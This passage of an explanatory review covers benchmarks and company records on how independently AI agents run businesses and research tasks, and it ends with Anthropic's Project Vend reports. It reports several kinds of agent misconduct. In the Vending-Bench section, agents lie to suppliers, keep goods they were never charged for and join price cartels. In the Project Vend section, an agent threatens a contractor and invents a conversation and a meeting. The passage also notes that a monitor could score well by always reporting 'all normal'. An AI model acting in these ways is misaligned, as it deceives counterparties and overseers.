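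The agents seem to have failed because their later messages built on false beliefs they had written down, such as "the business has failed". Earlier mistakes had a similar effect in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, though Backlund and Petersson's experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation. Running out of memory doesn't explain the failures. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, apart from its notes. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents stopped selling 51 days after they had filled that space, while Gemini 2.0 Pro agents stopped 86 days before they would have filled it. Giving GPT-4o mini a longer history made its results worse.

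### A full year with worse suppliers

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later released a harder version called *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try a bait and switch, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders to help it cope. Andon Labs also has agents running real shops.

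The instruction gives the locations of the agent's machine and storeroom, and specifies that the company will provide no further help and that the agent will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year. That balance defines "profit", which the one-line job description for the small shop left undefined.

The table combines results from the leaderboard with newer ones from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average over several runs.

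| Model | Bank balance after one year | Compared with the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times as much |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times as much |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times as much |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 times as much |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times as much |
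| Grok 4.3 | $35 | A loss of 93% |

The best models show no sign of the decline that ruined many early runs. Andon Labs finds that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Results still vary from run to run. The leaderboard lists margins of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5, so chance may explain part of the difference between Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5.

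There is no proper human baseline for the longer test. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, which would be about four times GPT-6 Astra's result. An ordinary person might do much worse. In the original test, the one human volunteer did much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on average.

The bank balance also doesn't reflect how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs describes a Claude Opus 5.5 agent that calculated figures about 21% below the prices it had paid, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests. In a version where several agents compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. A real owner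 might be sued for such conduct. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty.

### A start-up with dishonest clients

An agent that sets a vending machine's prices too high sees sales fall the next day. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), mistakes take longer to show. The agent is the chief executive of a start-up with $200,000, six clients and a fixed staff of eight. For one simulated year it chooses contracts, assigns staff to them and pays monthly wages. Completing jobs for a client builds trust, which can eventually halve the work that the client's later jobs require. Each completed job also raises the wages of everyone who worked on it. The agent therefore does best by taking well-paid jobs from a few good clients.

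About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their jobs, the work at least triples, so it is nearly impossible to finish on time. These clients pay as well as the others and carry no label, so the agent has to identify them from its own failures. To remember them for more than 20 turns, it has to write notes in a scratchpad that it sees on every turn, because the harness removes everything older from its history.

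Here is how one missing note could lead to a later loss, using the test's rules and invented numbers:

1. On turn 10, the agent accepts a $10,000 job that needs 800 units of work in seven days. Its staff can do 270 units a day, so it expects to finish in three days.
2. The job grows to 2,400 units, which would take nine days. The company misses the deadline, receives nothing, pays a penalty of 35% of the price, or $3,500, and loses some of the reputation it needs to win better contracts.
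3. The agent starts another job and writes nothing about the client.
4. By turn 40, the failure has disappeared from its history. The same client offers $12,000, the highest price on the market, and the agent accepts.
5. The second job fails in the same way and costs another $4,200. The staff have now spent two weeks earning nothing, while their wages still had to come out of the company's funds.

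The agent could have avoided the second loss by looking up its past results with the client. The instructions recommend this lookup, which takes a single command. But the agent has to decide to run it, whereas a warning in the scratchpad would have appeared on every turn.

About two-thirds of the runs contained no such warning. Half of the models accepted jobs from dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen at random. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to failure to detect these clients.

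The test covered 12 models from early 2026, with three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each finished with more than $1 million on average, while seven finished with less than their starting capital. The table shows how four models used their notes.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,270,000 | 0 of 3 | Rewrote its notes about 34 times a run and listed clients to avoid |
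| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | Wrote about two notes a run and repeated the same four commands |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | Wrote sound rules and then broke them |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | Described its problems accurately and did little about them |

Writing a fact down therefore did not ensure that a model would act on it. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a rule to do one job at a time, and on turn 8 it accepted four. Grok 4.20, with six days of money left, took a job from a client for whom it had never completed one. Even Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a job in August from a client on its blacklist, in a run that ended with $750,000, far below its average.

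A longer history doesn't always improve performance. He and colleagues tested four models with histories of 20 to 50 turns. Three did best with 30 turns, and all four got worse beyond their best length. Each setting had only three runs, so the exact best lengths are unreliable, but the result agrees with Vending-Bench, where a longer history didn't help either.

### When a simple rule does better

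He and colleagues also wrote a simple program for comparison, which always takes the best-paid job, assigns everyone to it and never checks a client's record. Gemini 3 Flash behaved in much the same way. In one run it accepted 12 jobs from dishonest clients and failed all 12, but it completed enough jobs for honest clients to cover the losses. It finished with almost four times as much money as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which planned far more but kept abandoning its good strategy.

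A larger start-up simulation supports the same warning. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which Princeton University researchers gave agents a fictional software company and $1 million. The agents had to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers for 500 simulated days. They had to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. Costs were immediate, but revenue often came weeks later. Most models went broke, and a rule-based program with no AI beat nearly all of them.

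*RetailBench* (2026) had seven models run a supermarket for 180 simulated days and compared them with an "oracle", a program that had information the agents lacked. Few of the models stayed in business to the end, and the best runs remained far behind the oracle in sales and final wealth. No human manager would have the oracle's information either, so this gap overstates how badly the agents did. Losing to a simple rule is stronger evidence of poor management, because a competent manager should be able to beat one.

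*RetailBench* traces the poor results to agents that gathered too little evidence, decided on superficial grounds and followed no consistent policy. These failings do more harm in running a supermarket than a vending machine, because food spoils and the agent has to manage shelf space, many suppliers and outside events as well as prices.

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that final wealth alone reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. It lists several newer simulations of online shops, some of which try to trace gains and losses to particular decisions. All of them rely on customers whose behaviour a developer has programmed. A simulated customer who receives stale crisps may ask for a refund, but is unlikely to tell other potential customers about it.

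### Samples of real jobs

Other tests give the agent work that people do for a living. TheAgentCompany, released in 2024 by a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, places the agent in a small simulated software firm with shared files, project boards and a chat system. Language models play its colleagues. The 175 tasks include programming, finance, administration and recruitment. Programs check most of the work in stages, and a language model judges some of it. The best agent at launch fully completed 24% of the tasks, and a paper by He and colleagues reports a best result of 30%. Both figures are now out of date. One early agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

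*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much paid remote work AI agents could automate. It uses 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design and video games. Half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. At launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

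OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers a much wider range of professions. Experienced people in 44 occupations contributed assignments based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

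OSWorld tests whether an agent can use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. When the original version was released in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks and people about 72%. A program checked the computer's state at the end of each task, for example whether a spreadsheet contained the right values. OSWorld 2.0 has longer workflows. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it, at roughly 40 minutes a task, and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at roughly 75 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse on part of the same test, even with Ma and colleagues' harness. The difference may come from the model, the harness, the choice of tasks or the scoring, so it doesn't measure progress alone.

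### Why one model gets such different scores

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat a human expert in about 39% of comparisons on GDPval, but completed 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use real professional work, but they differ in ways that matter for agents.

GDPval's briefs explain what the finished work should contain and come with the necessary reference files. When OpenAI cut the briefs to about 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find information, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. Employees often get even shorter briefs, such as "can you sort out the Henderson contract?", but they know whom to ask.

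The Remote Labor Index also has larger projects, and many need unusual file types. An agent that writes a good report may be unable to produce a 3D model that opens in an architect's software, or to watch its own animation and notice that a character's arm passes through a table. About 18% of the failed projects had technical problems such as corrupt, empty or unusable files. A language model that works mainly with text can't easily detect some of these problems before delivering the work.

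GDPval's experts choose the better of two pieces of work, whereas a client decides whether one piece is good enough to pay for. An agent could win most comparisons with clear, well-organised reports and still make a serious error in one report out of ten. An employer might reject that agent despite its high win rate.

Partial credit can hide a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues' 104 everyday assignments had 767 separate marking points. Their full harness averaged 0.821 but earned full marks on only 58 assignments, or 56%. If a client wants plans for a ten-room house and the agent leaves out the kitchen, the plans might score 0.9 even though the client would send them back. But an employee could add the kitchen in an hour, so counting the project as a failure would understate the agent's usefulness.

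The choice of grader also affects scores. Zheng and colleagues had two versions of Gemini grade the same set of results, and the newer version's scores were about three points lower. Removing either of the two harness components they studied changed scores by less than that. When two agents score within about three points of each other, an employer can't assume that the higher-scoring one is better unless the same grader scored both.

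### Many duties at once

All four tests give the agent one assignment at a time. Office workers usually have several unfinished assignments, and a message about one may change the deadline for another. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Boachie Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, simulated this by giving agents at least 45 office tasks in one continuous session. The tasks overlapped, some depended on others, and a session took between 500 and more than 1,500 steps.

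Ordinary computer-using agents completed two of 12 tasks (16.7%) when given a quarter of the full workload, and four of 46 (8.7%) when given all of it.

Jaye and colleagues blame four problems:

- The history of all the tasks filled the context window.
- Information from one task got mixed up with another.
- Tasks depended on one another in complicated ways, so an agent couldn't simply work down the list.
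- The agent had to reconsider its priorities each time something changed.

Their harness plans at several levels, assigns tasks to separate subagents and stores different kinds of information separately. In the best case it raised completion from 4.3% to 15.2%, and performance no longer fell as the workload grew. Letting agents learn from past experience helped most. The tasks came from the office section of the original OSWorld, and agents have become much better at using computers since these experiments, so the 15.2% figure is out of date. The drop in performance under a heavier load is more informative, because it appeared in three different agents.

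In a small shop, an agent that can pay an invoice, answer a complaint and reorder milk might still pay the wrong supplier when all three tasks arrive together. Testing each task separately would not reveal that problem.

### Noticing what needs doing

CORPGEN still gives the agent a list of tasks. The tests based on sample jobs also assign the work, and someone has already decided that the report or the animation is worth making. Nearly all of these tests measure how well an agent carries out assigned work, and few measure whether it notices that something needs doing, decides what matters most, or takes no action when none is needed.

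Simulated businesses come closer to self-directed work. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent has to decide for itself to find a new supplier when one closes, or to stock more drinks before a hot weekend. In YC-Bench, an agent is right to turn down a well-paid job from a dishonest client. The best results in these tests are evidence that agents can choose their own subgoals within an assigned purpose.

But the harness supplies much of the initiative. In the original Vending-Bench, the agent received a report every morning, and the harness prompted it to continue its mission whenever it stopped using its tools. YC-Bench's instructions list the steps for each turn and require the agent to always have a job in progress. If an agent decided to take on no new work for a week so that the staff could finish their existing work properly, that decision would count only through its effect on the final bank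 balance.

One of Backlund and Petersson's side experiments suggests that agents may depend on such pressure. When they removed the $2 daily fee, agents running GPT-4o mini did not sell more, although they had more money to spend. They seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. GPT-4o mini is an old and weak model, but newer ones have also been idle without a definite task. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents a computer and $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time.

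Andon Labs has also begun to test whether agents can choose a business. In early December 2026, the page for its *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 businesses, which had all lost money and had made 12 sales between them. Most new businesses lose money at first, so the losses are weak evidence of poor judgement. The results do show how much easier the vending-machine agent's job is, since someone else has already chosen the product line, the location and the customers.

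Testing whether an agent judges well when to act is harder than testing whether it can finish a task. Ferreira gives the example of a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from a work system, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant could notice all three and still fail by interrupting three times or by starting with the wrong one. The right order depends on details. If the family messages were about a child on the way to hospital, they would come first.

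Scoring such decisions by the percentage that are correct could be very misleading. Suppose an agent watches over a shop for 100 days and needs to act on ten of them. An agent that never did anything would make the right decision on 90% of days. One that emailed the owner every day would catch all ten problems but be wrong on the other 90 days. A useful test would have to count missed problems and needless actions separately, and weight them by the harm they cause. A needless email wastes a minute of the owner's time, while an unreported broken freezer could ruin a week's stock.

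## What companies' records show about working without human help

Companies' own records include many difficulties of real work that simulations leave out, such as a colleague's vague request or a tool that breaks halfway through a job. The most detailed records come from AI companies, whose researchers use agents to help build the next models. OpenAI published figures on this work in September and November 2026, and Google did so in October. Anthropic publishes its own index and let METR examine its internal data. All three companies sell agents and have an interest in how the figures look, but the records cover work that somebody needed and include many failures.

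### How OpenAI counts a success

For its September figures, OpenAI used one AI agent to judge the work of others:

1. Researchers give agents tasks in the course of their ordinary work.
2. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judges whether the agent did what the researcher asked.
3. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, for example four to eight hours.
4. For each group, it works out how often the agents succeeded and how often a person intervened. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and its graph omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

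Leaving out the uncertain cases could distort the success rate considerably. Suppose the agent clearly succeeds in 40 of 100 sessions, clearly fails in 40, and produces work the classifier can't judge in the other 20. This method would give a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain cases are also more likely to be tasks where success is a matter of judgement, so the success rates mainly describe tasks with verifiable results.

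The task lengths are estimates, so they are less reliable than METR's, which mostly come from timing people. OpenAI also updated its method for the November figures, as Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so they don't form a single series with the earlier ones.

### Success by length and by kind of work

OpenAI reported that its agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Better models may explain only part of this rise. The company cautioned that its researchers had changed which tasks they gave to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Such a change can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. For example, if agents always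 complete 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% when the first kind grows from 20% to 50% of their work.

Work may have shifted toward easier tasks in this way. In September, OpenAI reported notable growth since January in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, two of the kinds of work at which agents do best. But for such a shift to add 23 percentage points to the success rate, the easier kind of task in the example would have to grow by 43 points as a share of all the work, a drastic change in seven months. OpenAI also found that its researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which probably pushed success rates down. Better agents therefore seem likely to account for most of the rise.

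The figures vary widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines OpenAI's November figures with others from TechRadar and the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, so they may overlap with the narrower ones.

| Kind of work | Share that agents finished on their own |
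|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

A training run, in which a model learns from data, can last for weeks. An agent that monitors one reads charts and error messages and reports anything unusual. This work resembles the recurring duties of a job more than most benchmark tasks do, so the high success rate is encouraging. But that rate doesn't separate missed problems from false alarms, and if most checks find nothing wrong, an agent could score well by always reporting "all normal".

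Code that runs finished models has to be fast as well as correct, and fit into a large existing system. An agent can easily write code that works on its own but slows down the rest of the system. That may be why the success rate is so low, though OpenAI's figures don't establish the cause.

Some evidence of the agents' usefulness doesn't depend on a classifier. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and it knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. Several teams also held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers now seem to take many of these questions to agents, which fits the agents' 72% success rate on technical questions.

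A research project combines several kinds of work. An agent might build the infrastructure for an experiment, launch the training run, monitor it and analyse the result. If its chances at the four stages were independent, it would get through all of them without help about 7% of the time:

0.43 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58 ≈ 0.07

The true figure could well be higher, because an agent that understands one stage of an experiment is more likely to understand the next. Even so, a person would probably have to step in at some point in most projects.

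### Who chooses the work

OpenAI's records also show that people largely keep the high-level planning of research for themselves. For September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents produced more in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output.

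This probably understates their part in planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. The decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while its code may run to thousands of lines.

Researchers' accounts of where ideas came from are more direct evidence. According to Infobae, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training) GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. The models had helped carry those ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

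People have trouble remembering accurately who thought of what in a long conversation. They may give themselves too much credit, or credit an agent with an idea they had hinted at themselves. The change between the two models is interesting, but the evidence for it is a few people's recollections about one stage of the work.

Some of the researchers said that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", meaning poor work that people have to check closely before building on it. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations.

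Researchers still value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, its category for models that can speed up the development of new AI. A model can greatly speed up research even if people choose all of it.

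### Google's smaller claims

Google claims less for its agents than OpenAI does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied a model released in October, found that AI research at the company has not accelerated significantly from end to end. It also found that AI is automating some components of that research while people remain involved.

Google also released a chart of how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths. Naam's nine-minute figure comes from this chart. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the agents are improving.

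This kind of assessment is new for Google. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi criticizes other parts of the safety report. He objects that it switches which older model it compares the new one with, so that the new one always comes out ahead. The clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such choices wouldn't explain the modest findings on research, but they are a reason to be careful with results that the company selected.

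Before Gemini 4 launched, people with direct access to the work told Bloomberg that the model performed worse when employees used it than on benchmarks, especially on certain coding tasks. Google denied that the model was underperforming, and an employee familiar with its development denied that it struggled with messy, real-world code. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* gives both accounts. The critics and the employee were anonymous, so it is hard to tell which account is right, though the complaint fits the pattern in OpenAI's figures.

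Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has since sounded more confident about AI's contribution. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports an interview in which he partly credited the Gemini 4 models' progress to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He gave no details or measurements, and said that Google would never entirely give up human supervision. His statement could be consistent with the October findings if AI had sped up some components without yet speeding up the whole process. An earlier example is AlphaEvolve, an agent that made a key part of Gemini's architecture 23% faster in 2025. But a company also has reasons to sound more optimistic in an interview than in a safety report.

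### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents are more independent. A task that Claude leads may still include human corrections, so Anthropic's standard is looser in that respect. But its 26% is a share of all research and development, including work that nobody gave to an agent, while OpenAI's rates cover only the tasks that researchers delegated. If researchers delegated half of their tasks and agents finished 46% of those alone, the agents would have completed 23% of all the tasks without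 help.

In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A model that judged "most of a task" a little generously could raise the share considerably, because many tasks probably lie near the boundary. The increase is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the 26% is an estimate.

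### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had much more access to Anthropic than an outside organisation normally gets. Its investigators saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and spending, internal surveys, and documents about research contributions AI had made autonomously. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger thezvi quotes their conclusions at length.

METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not grown faster than before. That does not settle the disagreement,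 because spending also pays for staff, data and experiments.

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, the agents may not have been working alone. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours. With an agent, she spends five hours explaining what she wants, reading the results and correcting them. She now works twice as fast, even though the agent never finished anything without her help.

This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that AI mainly assists them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The staff's account is a self-report, but it is more credible because it makes Anthropic's agents sound less independent than the company might like.

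Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. The arrangement still let METR disclose that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on that material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't judge the missing evidence for themselves.

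### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes and the benchmarks

Naam's 80% lengths are nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based lengths are 41 times as long for Google's agents, or about six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI's, or nearly nine hours.

Part of the difference may come from whose working time each source measures. METR's times come from skilled people who were new to the task, while a company estimating how long its own work takes may have in mind a specialist who already knows the code. Naam acknowledges that METR expected specialists to be faster, perhaps by as much as ten times. A tenfold difference, the top of that range, would reduce the gaps to 4.1 and 3.3, or about seven or eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. If specialists are only three times as fast, gaps of about 14 and 11 remain.

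The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. OpenAI's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the required rate makes a large difference to the length. METR's S-shaped curve can show how large. If the middle of each of OpenAI's ranges is taken as 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the curves that pass through its figures give these lengths:

| Required success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
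|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% lengths are rough because they lie far below the range that OpenAI's two figures cover. The October value equals Naam's partly by coincidence, since only his includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. The change in the mix of tasks could also have distorted both rows.

With those cautions, the table suggests that Naam is right about reliability but only partly right about progress. He argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can handle grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters predicted. Between March and October, the lengths in the table barely changed at 80% success but more than doubled at 50%, a doubling time of about five months. That is slower than the most recent trend on METR's chart but faster than the seven-month doubling time METR first reported.

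The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. These failures may have little to do with length, since a researcher can ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool can break, as easily in a ten-minute task as in a five-hour one. If 15% of requests were impossible to complete as written, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing those impossible requests from OpenAI's October figures would roughly double the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, to a little over half an hour.

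Naam adjusted for this problem, so his figure for OpenAI is higher than the one the company reported. The right size for the adjustment is uncertain because it depends on how many requests were really at fault. Knowing how often a human colleague would succeed with the same requests would help, but neither company has published that comparison.

Counting only unaided successes also penalises an agent for asking sensible questions. If a researcher writes "rerun last week's test with the new data" and there were two tests last week, a good employee would ask which one. If an agent asked, the task would no longer count as completed alone, but an agent that guessed correctly would get full credit.

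Researchers' choices about what to delegate could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers presumably avoid giving agents work they expect to go badly, which would make the agents look more capable than they are. But a researcher can often do a routine ten-minute task in the time it takes to describe it, so the short tasks they do delegate may be unusually awkward. That would lower the agents' success rate on short tasks and therefore the 80% length.

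Naam credits *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly, with warning that times on benchmarks and in real work might differ greatly. He still estimates that the original scenario was more than 100 times too high for real research tasks. Different definitions of working time and a few impossible requests could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but probably not a gap of more than 100-fold.

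Naam's point about reliability is more useful to an employer. An employer who needs at least four successes in five and can't spare the time to check the work should give these agents only short tasks. If the result is quick to check, the employer could give them an afternoon's work and still save time, even though they will often fail.

### How often people step in

In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, according to company records reported by ixbt.com. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running, so each researcher's agents ran for a total of about 46 hours a day, 11 times as much as in May. Nobody can follow that much work step by step in a day, so the researchers were not guiding every step.

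Running time does not show how much of the work was useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes this point about an earlier figure, from August, of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The figure measured how much work OpenAI was handing to agents and did not mean that agents could replace three researchers.

The average also hides differences between people. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at some point, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Some of these were probably subagents, which are directed by another agent. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day, compared with $23,000 for the researcher at the 90th percentile. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few people seemed comfortable working out how to use many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly.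 The average may therefore greatly understate how closely a typical researcher watches each agent.

People still step in often on longer tasks. In the six months covered by OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. The figure would count a task the same way whether a researcher answered one question in six hours, which is ordinary management, or corrected the agent thirty times, which is close to constant direction.

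People mostly step in on matters of judgement. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents have trouble planning experiments, judging which results matter and writing good code. Because work that looks finished can hide mistakes, a researcher may also have to read all of it to see whether it needs correcting. A count of interventions may leave out this checking, which takes time even when the agent has done everything right.

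The amount of help an agent needs also depends on the work. An agent monitoring a training run often needs no help until something goes wrong. An agent writing the code that runs a model for customers fails or needs help about three-quarters of the time. People decide which models to train, which results to pursue, and whether to release what they have built. OpenAI's researchers direct those decisions continually but give very little direction on many of the individual steps.

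## Case reports of agents given a business or a project

Case reports show how a single assignment went from start to finish, which company records can't do because they average over thousands of tasks. Some of the reports cover much looser assignments than the ones OpenAI's researchers hand out. Each report covers only one case and is usually written by the people who set it up.

### A shop in an office

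In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, email a wholesaler and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

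Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. With the discount, a snack bought for $2 and priced at $2.50 would sell for $1.88, a loss of 12 cents. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

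The strangest failure began on 31 March, when Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

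The agent recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, in which the security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. In the simulated vending business, false beliefs that agents had written down often ruined the rest of the run. Here a second false belief happened to end the trouble caused by the first, but an owner couldn't rely on an agent recovering this way.

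### Newer models and an AI manager

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers and suppliers, and collect payment before ordering. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved every purchase. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

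Anthropic kept changing the models, the tools and the instructions, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The company thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the accounts even if the agent had stayed the same.

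Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence." Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, helped more, probably because its job was clearly separate.

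People could still manipulate the agents or lead them into trouble. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered a person who had reported shoplifting a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal journalists, whom Anthropic let test a machine in their newsroom, persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", partly to get them out of situations like these.

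### A shop with human staff

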